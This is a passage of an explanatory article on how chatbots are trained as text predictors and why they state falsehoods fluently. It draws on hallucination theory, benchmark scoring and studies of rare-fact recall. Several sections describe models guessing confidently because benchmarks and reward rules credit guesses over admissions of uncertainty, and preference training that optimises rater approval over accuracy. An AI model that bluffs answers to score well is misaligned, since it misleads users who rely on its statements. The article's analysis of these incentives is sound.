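# Language Models as Text Predictors, and Which of Their Outputs Need Checking

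## How is a chatbot made, and why is it called a text predictor?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given passage. Companies first train the model to predict existing text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, is usually the largest. They then train the model on example answers that paid contractors write, on contractors' judgments of which answers are better, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. A chatbot is called a text predictor because its model learns to predict text in pretraining, and because the finished program still writes one small piece at a time.

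Many people use this history to decide which of a chatbot's answers to check. They reason that a program that learned by predicting text should be reliable on subjects people have written about often and unreliable on the rest. How well this reasoning holds depends on the details of the training.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. An algorithm builds the vocabulary of tokens by starting with the 256 byte values that computers use to store characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that appears most often in a large body of text, makes that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, puts the vocabulary of GPT-4, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, at 100,277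 tokens. In that vocabulary, "hello world" is two tokens, "helloworld" splits after the h, and "HELLO WORLD" becomes "HEL", "LO" and " WORLD".

Given some tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, and the whole list is a probability distribution over the next token. Take the sentence "The kettle is on the stove", and suppose a model has processed everything up to the last word. With invented numbers, part of its output might look like this:

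| Possible next token | Probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| table | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| counter | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| moon | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| all other tokens together | 0.1499 | (depends on the token) |

The last column holds the score that drives pretraining. Nobody has to mark the model's answer, since the text already contains the right one. The score, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

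loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Here the next token is "stove", so the loss is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If it had been "moon", the loss would have been 9.21. If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss would have been 0. The loss for a longer text is the sum of the losses for its tokens, and training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce that total.

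Truth appears nowhere in this formula. A false sentence in the training text counts in the same way as a true one.

Karpathy shows training in progress on a reproduction of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each update to the weights used a million tokens and took about seven seconds, and the full run needed 32,000 updates. After 20 updates, the model's output was a jumble of word fragments. After about 400, roughly one per cent of the run, it produced some coherent phrases, such as "Gordon showed me" and "great companions", but the sentences around them still made no sense.

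Commercial training runs are far bigger. Meta used 15 trillion tokens to set the 405 billion weights of its 2024 model Llama 3.1. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives only a range, more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Its sources include web pages, software code, mathematics, licensed data, physical texts the company acquired, and text generated by other models. A current model therefore learns to predict more than internet writing.

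The idea of measuring language by guessing it is much older than chatbots. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a game in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learns the correct letter after each miss. On one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. After the letters "REA", the subject guessed the rest of "reading lamp" without an error, which takes some knowledge of desks and rooms as well as spelling. Most misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where the passage could continue in many ways. In a variant where the subject kept guessing until correct, the subject got 79 of 102 symbols on the first try.

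Context made the guesses much more accurate. With no preceding letters, the best guess (a space) is right about 18% of the time, but with 100 preceding letters, Shannon's subject was right on the first guess 80 times in 100. Shannon estimated from such results that ordinary literary English carries only about one bit of information per letter, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. Because Shannon had relied on a single subject, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. Shannon's estimate, like a language model's loss, measures how surprising the text is to a predictor that has seen what came before.

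A trained predictor writes text by sampling. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, so in the kettle example it would pick "stove" about 60 times in 100 and "table" about 15. It adds that token to the text, computes a new distribution for the longer text, and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different answers. An unlucky draw early in a sentence also stays in the text, and the rest of the sentence has to fit it.

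### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained, and it continues documents. Karpathy typed "What is 2+2?" into the base version of Llama 3.1 three times. The first continuation gave the answer 4, then became a short essay on mathematics as objective truth. The second discussed whether the answer was 4 or 22, and why people group numbers the way they do. The third treated the question as the title of a blog post and added a notice that there were no comments yet. Each could plausibly follow those words on a web page, but a user would expect an assistant to say that the answer is 4 and perhaps offer more help.

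OpenAI published a similar comparison when it introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it built from the base model GPT-3. Both models were asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same sort, such as to explain gravity, the big bang or evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's poor behavior to its training, which taught it to predict the next word and not to do what a user wanted. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, explained that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A webpage with one such request probably has several, which would explain why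 GPT-3 replied with more of them.

GPT-3 probably did hold information about the moon landing. In OpenAI's view, the later training mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already has, because that training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made InstructGPT, a method that later chatbots have broadly followed. They hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with answers that contractors had written to demonstrate good behaviour. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual loss for fine-tuning as minus the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the question and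 the answer so far. The model is therefore still predicting text during fine-tuning, but the text is now a helpful person's reply.

Preference training works differently. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, a better answer and a worse one. On these pairs they trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, r. Its loss for one pair is

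−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), a function that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one 0, the reward model has in effect predicted with probability 0.88 that a contractor would prefer the better one. The language model then wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the weights toward answers with higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model kept it from chasing quirks in the scoring.

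This step trains the model to maximise contractors' predicted approval, which overlaps with accuracy but isn't the same. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts preference training at between 100 million and 10 billion tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining. Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, which is called direct preference optimization.

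The next stage is training on checkable answers. The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, went through fine-tuning, preference training and this stage in that order. Here a fixed rule replaces the reward model. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a program compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. This stage requires a way to check the model's answers, but no human solutions for it to imitate.

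Models in this stage develop habits that nobody wrote out for them. Willison (2025) quotes a year-end review in which Karpathy describes them breaking problems into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until something works. In the same quoted review, Karpathy says this training gave so much capability for the money that in 2025 companies used computing power for it that they had originally intended for pretraining. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) also names this training as the main focus of that year, but still calls pretraining the foundation for everything else. Researchers disagree about whether "text predictor" is still a useful description of a model after so much of this training.

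In practice, the training stages can overlap or be skipped. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 openly available models through their training. The developers of one family, OLMo-3, introduced text containing instructions before pretraining ended. They also trained some versions by reward directly from the base model, without first training them on example answers. The Apertus models had instruction-style sources in their pretraining mix. Recent base models have often been trained on a good deal of text in the form of requests and replies, so they may handle a request better than GPT-3 handled the one about the moon landing.

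### The weights and the context window

A company stops changing a model's weights when it releases the model. Manning's *Misconceptions, Limits, and Eminent Abilities of LLMs* explains that a prompt can steer the output but does not alter what the model has learned. A user who corrects a chatbot adds to the text it is working from, and the correction is gone when a new conversation starts unless the product saves it and puts it back in. Companies may later use conversations to train the next model, as Anthropic does with chats that users allow it to use.

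A model's context window holds the text it is working from at a given moment. This includes the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, any search results, and the part of the answer already written. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 takes up to a million tokens of input, which is enough for several long books.

The weights hold a less exact record of the training text. Llama 3.1 had about 37 tokens of training text for each weight, far too many for it to store all the text word for word. Karpathy compares the weights to a zip file of the internet that has lost detail. *Deep dive into LLMs like ChatGPT (Andrej Karpathy)* (2025), a listener's notes on the same lecture, compares them to a vague recollection of something read a month ago.

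Karpathy's next prompt shows the difference. Given the opening of a list of the top ten landmarks in Paris, the Llama base model wrote that the lift up the Eiffel Tower costs 13.50 euros and the stairs 4.50. Those prices came from the weights, with no source or date, so a reader can't tell from the sentence whether they were current, out of date or a blend of several pages. If the user had pasted in the tower's price list, the model could have copied the right numbers from its context window.

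A model's weights do not update when facts such as prices change. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which events are missing from its training text. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but the cutoff is not exact, since the company's training summary mentions some data from as late as July 2026, the month of release. Events shortly before the cutoff are probably covered thinly too, because people go on writing about an event for years and the training text includes only the first reports. Chatbots with a search tool can get newer information by fetching pages into the context window, which does not change the weights.

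### What the training leads one to expect

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and mention another common definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Anthropic (2026) tells the public that it means stating false information as if it were true. In practice, the word covers both plausible false statements and statements that the model's sources don't support. Suppose a user pastes in the minutes of a meeting, and the model's summary says the meeting was on a Tuesday. If the minutes don't give the day, "Tuesday" is a hallucination, even if it happens to be right.

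An output is grounded when a source in the context window supports it, whether supplied by the user or retrieved by a search tool. A grounded statement can still be false, since the source may be wrong, but the user can examine the source. Verification means checking an output against something other than the model's own output, such as meeting minutes, a reference work, a calculator or a test suite. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not verify the answer, because the same weights produce the reply.

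Pretraining pushes a base model to match how often each answer appears in its training texts. Suppose that 70% of the texts that mention a person's year of birth give one year, and 30% give another. If the model puts probability q on the majority year and the rest on the other, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is 1.39 at q = 0.99, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.61 at q = 0.7, which is the minimum. A model that matches the split will therefore give the minority year in about three out of ten samples.

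When many texts agree, as they do on the capital of France, training pushes the probability of one answer close to 1. Karpathy applies the same reasoning to whole languages, saying that a developer who filters Spanish pages out of the training data should expect a model that is not very good at Spanish. The name of a village's first postmaster may have appeared on only one web page, or on none. The model has had thousands of examples of how sentences about postmasters are written and which surnames are common in the region, but almost nothing that identifies the right name. It reaches its lowest loss by spreading its probability over many likely names. Sampling then picks one, and the resulting sentence is as fluent as one that names Paris as the capital of France.

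Fine-tuning and preference training can change what a model does in such a case, for instance by teaching it to admit that it does not know. Training on checkable answers can build skill in mathematics and code beyond anything in the original text. Still, a testable starting expectation is that output should be sound where the training text was plentiful and consistent, and guesswork elsewhere.

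## Why does a model state falsehoods as fluently as facts?

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author of their paper. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three were wrong, although one of them, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", is a plausible title for a computer science dissertation.

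"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a statistical explanation. It argues that pretraining produces false guesses even when the training text contains no mistakes, and that most of the tests developers use to judge a finished model reward guessing.

### Writing statements and judging them

A proof that pretraining causes errors can't apply to every language model, because some never err. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free training set. But both are terrible at predicting new text, so the proof has to be about models that predict well.

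Kalai and colleagues get there by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. Now build a test in which half the items come from real, valid text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, count a statement as "judged valid" when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and as "judged an error" otherwise. Then

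error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares two totals for the statements above the cutoff: the probability the model gives them, and the share of real text they make up. It is the difference between the two.

The inequality follows from the two ways to misjudge a statement. One is to put an error above the cutoff. The model writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the misjudgment shows up directly in its output. The other is to put a valid statement below the cutoff. The statements below the cutoff make up some share of real text, and the model gives them the same total probability, to within δ. The valid ones can account for very little of that total, at most 1/|E| each. The rest must go to errors, so the model will sometimes write them.

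If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible statements, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. It gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, and so classifies them all as errors. Half the test consists of valid statements, so the model's error rate on it is 1/2. No statement is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate in writing of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

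Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the statements above the cutoff too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower its loss, so training pushes the total back down. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a predictor's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days meets a similar standard.

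Kalai and colleagues attribute a language model's false statements to fitting the distribution of text, rather than to writing one token at a time. In their account, a program that fitted the distribution in some other way would make the same kind of errors. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" does have to continue with some date, but they reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

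Models also make errors when a clear pattern exists but the model is too simple to capture it. Old trigram models, for example, predicted each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Modern models complete both sentences correctly, but better models don't help in the same way with birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern.

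### Facts that appear only once

Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and large models seldom get it wrong. Predicting a base model's error rate on birthdays in general requires knowing how often it will be asked about a person it has learned nothing about. An idea of Alan Turing's makes it possible to estimate this frequency from the training text alone.

In a set of 10,000 birthday statements, 2,000 might each concern a person who appears nowhere else in the set. A statement drawn at random then has a 20% chance of concerning someone whom none of the others mention. A new statement from the same source should therefore concern someone absent from the set about 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues call this figure the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training statements, N.

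Suppose a base model is asked for people's birthdays, with each person coming up as often as in the original source of its training data, and it always names a date. About 20% of the questions will concern people who weren't in the training data. The model will guess about one in 365 of those birthdays correctly, so it will be wrong on just under 20% of all questions even if it has memorised all its training data. If it has memorised less, it will make more errors, so its expected error rate is about 20% or more.

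In this example, the model may be right about all 2,000 people who appear once. They matter because their number indicates how many other people the text has missed. Experiments are needed to find out how well real models reproduce rare facts.

The theorem puts a guarantee behind the estimate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for luck in which facts the training text happened to include. When N is 10,000 this term is about 0.90, which swamps a singleton rate of 0.20, so for the small pile the 20% is an estimate and the theorem guarantees nothing. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the term falls to 0.005. A perfectly calibrated base model must then err on at least 19% of the questions. The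 authors also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes out close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under the same conditions.

Those conditions are strict. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Each fact can be written in only one way. The training text contains no falsehoods, and the model is asked questions in the same proportions as in training. Real text contains mistakes and states the same fact in many ways, and the authors expect both to raise error rates. Text in which people admit ignorance lowers the singleton rate, because "I don't know Zdan's birthday" counts toward N but not as a singleton.

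The singleton idea comes from an earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which concerns a model that writes without a question to answer. The paper's example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were divine. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences about strangers' lunches will produce mostly falsehoods, however natural they sound. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the sentences it writes of this type.

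That theorem also requires that no single unseen fact be far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the same bound, shows that without this condition, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound is uninformative. The 2025 paper added questions and "I don't know" replies to the analysis, along with the link between writing and judging.

The two theorems set a minimum error rate for arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts, but a good share of real hallucinations have other causes. Kalai and Vempala point out that invented books and articles, among the best-known cases, do not fit this explanation well. A published article usually appears in several places, such as an index and its author's CV, so few articles should appear only once in the training data. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to invent them, or to get arithmetic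 wrong. They suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, since the weights have to store a great deal besides titles.

### Why later training keeps the guessing

Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know" where a base model would make up a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than abstaining. The guess also has to be specific to earn the point, so "30 September" is a better answer under this scoring than "sometime in autumn".

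A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points.

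"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten prominent benchmarks and finds that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Suppose two models have learned the same facts, and one abstains when unsure while the other always guesses. The guesser will score higher on those nine benchmarks, so a developer who chooses between training methods by benchmark score will choose the one that produced the guesser.

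Benchmarks don't change a model's weights, and the authors accept that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They argue that evaluations influence what developers aim for. Training on checkable answers could have a more direct effect, because a rule that rewards right answers and treats wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty alike favors guessing, as the benchmarks do. Human raters' preference for confident answers may add to this effect. A survey of scoring rules shows that there is an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models the incentive explains.

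*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold in each test question. For instance, the instructions might say to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. Some human exams have done something similar, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The paper recommends making this change in mainstream benchmarks, since a few specialist hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of others that reward guessing. The best threshold depends on the use, but when the threshold is stated, a model can do well at any level by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above it.

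A comparison by Kalai and colleagues, published by OpenAI, shows how much a right-or-wrong score can hide. It compares the company's gpt-5-thinking-mini with its older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table applies the 3-point penalty to the published figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
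| Points per 100 questions, errors costing 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the two models had learned about the same amount, which they may not have, then about one in 25 of o4-mini's additional guesses was right. The newer model was also wrong more often than it was right, and under the penalty a program that never answered would have outscored both. OpenAI hadn't told either model about a penalty, and the models differ in more than how readily they guess, so the comparison can't show that scoring rules made the difference.

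### Hallucination rates in 2026

A larger test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models have no search tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a reliable table, the question counts as not attempted.

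The benchmark's hallucination rate has a particular definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and it is the share of those to which the model gave a wrong answer. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. A separate net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer, and scales the result to run from −100 to 100.

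When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

By October 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to a revised set of 3,000 questions that left out those that had become too easy. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the Google model had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, the second lowest of any model. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released to selected users a month earlier, had the lowest rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.

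The last two columns of the table below and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 were calculated from the published figures. The final column leaves out partly correct answers. The 2025 and 2026 rows use different question sets, so only models from the same year can be compared directly.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
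|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The two 2025 models show why the definition matters. GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, yet an answer from either was about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku could answer fewer of the questions correctly, but it declined to answer most of the ones it couldn't. For someone who already has an answer, the useful figure is in the last column, and companies rarely advertise it.

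All of these figures come from deliberately hard questions. The authors wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure the set was difficult enough. Error rates on everyday questions should be far lower.

Greater knowledge and newer training haven't reliably reduced the guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark. Its hallucination rate is 59%, nine points above GPT-6 Astra's, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rates for Google's models fell. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported 91% for that earlier model, on the older questions. A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. Kalai and colleagues make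 the same point with Māori. A model that has learned none of the language can decline every question in it, but one that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence.

This spread supports the claim that guessing depends on more than pretraining. Every model here learned by predicting text and was told to abstain when unsure. If pretraining alone determined guessing, the leading models would be unlikely to range from 4% to 59%. The figures don't show what Google did differently. They are also little evidence for or against the singleton theorem, because it concerns base models and the benchmark tests finished ones.

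The models' ranking depends on the penalty for an error. On the older questions in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43, practically a tie. Argon answered 50% of all the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%; Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%. If each error deducted 3 points instead of 1, Argon would lead by roughly 28 to 6.

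Some leaderboards now account for this. In its general model ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Under those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong gains from one more guess only if the guess is at least 67% likely to be right. The same ranking gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, where making any guess is still better than not answering.

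### Can a model avoid hallucinating?

Kalai and Vempala caution in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, despite the title, their result does not prove hallucination can never be eliminated. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, though it is of limited use as a chatbot.

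The theorem allows this because it applies to calibrated models. In the earlier example of the person whose birthday the training text never mentions, the possible replies could also include "I don't know". A model that always gives that reply makes no errors. Its δ is 1, the largest possible value, because it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the real text. Subtracting 1 makes the formula's minimum error rate negative, so the formula no longer rules out any error rate.

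A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure of a birthday predicts text less well, because it gives the date almost no probability and so has a very high loss wherever a document states it. Pretraining therefore discourages a base model from abstaining, except where people in the training text admitted ignorance themselves, though later training can reverse this.

Other theorists, cited by Kalai and colleagues, have proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. Declining to answer fits this result because it leaves out some valid statements.

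Abstaining also loses some right answers. At a threshold of 75%, a model doesn't answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, though most of those answers would have been correct. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on the older question set was five points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and greater caution may be part of the reason. A threshold also doesn't remove every error. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure, and judges its own chances perfectly, can still get up to one answer in ten wrong.

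## Which facts does a model know, and which does it guess?

Most facts people ask about appear in fewer documents than the capital of France but in more than a stranger's birthday, which may appear in only one. A model's chance of recalling such a fact without looking it up depends mainly on how often the training text stated it, but also on whether the texts agreed and how many different ways they worded it.

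### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in a model's training text that were relevant to each question in two standard sets of factual questions. They used models whose training text is public, such as BLOOM. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

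These counts overstate how many documents give the answer. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of those documents contained enough information to answer the question. So of ten matching documents, perhaps only three or four state the fact.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. To test the effect of documents more directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then deleted every matching document for a sample of questions and trained a second model on the remaining text, about 70% of the original. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. On questions that had few, both models did about equally badly, because the first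 had learned few of the answers to begin with. This is good evidence that training on the matching documents causes a model to answer correctly.

Users can often tell how well known a subject is, even though they can't count the documents about it in a private training set. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. They turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Two smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion weights, answered 15% and 16% of those 4,000 correctly. Larger models did better overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from questions about popular subjects.

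Some of the models' correct answers were guesses. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, because the country can often be guessed from the name. When asked for something's colour, they tended to answer "red". On questions where the name usually gives little clue, such as who directed a film, accuracy was low for obscure subjects and rose with popularity. A correct answer about an obscure person's nationality may therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot will be right about the person's career.

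### Exposures and storage

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how many times a model needs to see a fact to learn it. They used biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people, so that they controlled exactly what each model saw, and trained small models until each fact had come up 1,000 times. This can take far fewer than 1,000 passes through the training text, because a fact may appear many times in one pass. In their example, one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large web archive might do so a million times.

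Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit per weight when trained on each fact 100 times. Picking one birthday out of 365 takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, so a birthday needs four or five weights at the higher capacity. At 1.8 bits per weight, which they found a model could reliably reach, the birthdays of a billion people would fit in about 4.7 billion weights, not counting the space needed to tell the people apart.

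Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate how many weights a model has when its maker keeps the number secret, gives a range of two to four bits per weight. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Space therefore matters when a model has to store everything, but for any one obscure fact, the more immediate problem is too little repetition. A village postmaster's name that appears on a single web page gets one or a handful of exposures, compared with a thousand in the experiment.

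### What larger models have changed

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare facts, those with fewer than 100 matching documents. That is over a million times as many weights as a trillion-weight model has. They also doubted that collecting more web text would help much, because facts that were rare in one of their five collections were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

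That forecast now looks too pessimistic. Claude Opus 5.5 answers 65% of Artificial Analysis' expert-level questions correctly without a search tool. The forecast was based on different questions, so this score doesn't directly refute it, but the score would be surprising if models needed 10¹⁸ weights to learn obscure facts. More training text may explain part of the gain. Models in 2022 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion. If the mix of text stayed the same, a fact that appeared ten times in 300 billion tokens would appear 500 times in 15 trillion. It would still be rare compared with other facts, but the model would have many more chances to learn it.

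Models now recognise most famous people. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna the names of 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles between October 2025 and October 2026. The models recognised between 93% and 99% of them.

Small models that can run on a laptop still have large gaps in their knowledge. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,500 questions, a third of which came from Mallen and colleagues' set. It counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly in two different wordings. The version of Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion weights did this for 6.5% of the questions, and the version with 9 billion did it for 19.1%. The best of the eight was a Llama model with only 3 billion weights, which reached 20.9%, so size is not the only factor. A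 user who moves from a leading chatbot to a small model on a phone should expect far more guessing.

### Different wordings and the reversal curse

A model may be able to recite a sentence but not use the fact in it. In earlier work on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models that had seen each biography in only one form could reproduce it but mostly failed questions about it. When the training text gave the same facts in several wordings and sentence orders, the models could answer most of the questions. So if a hundred websites copied an official's name from one press release, a model is less likely to answer questions about that official correctly than the number of copies suggests.

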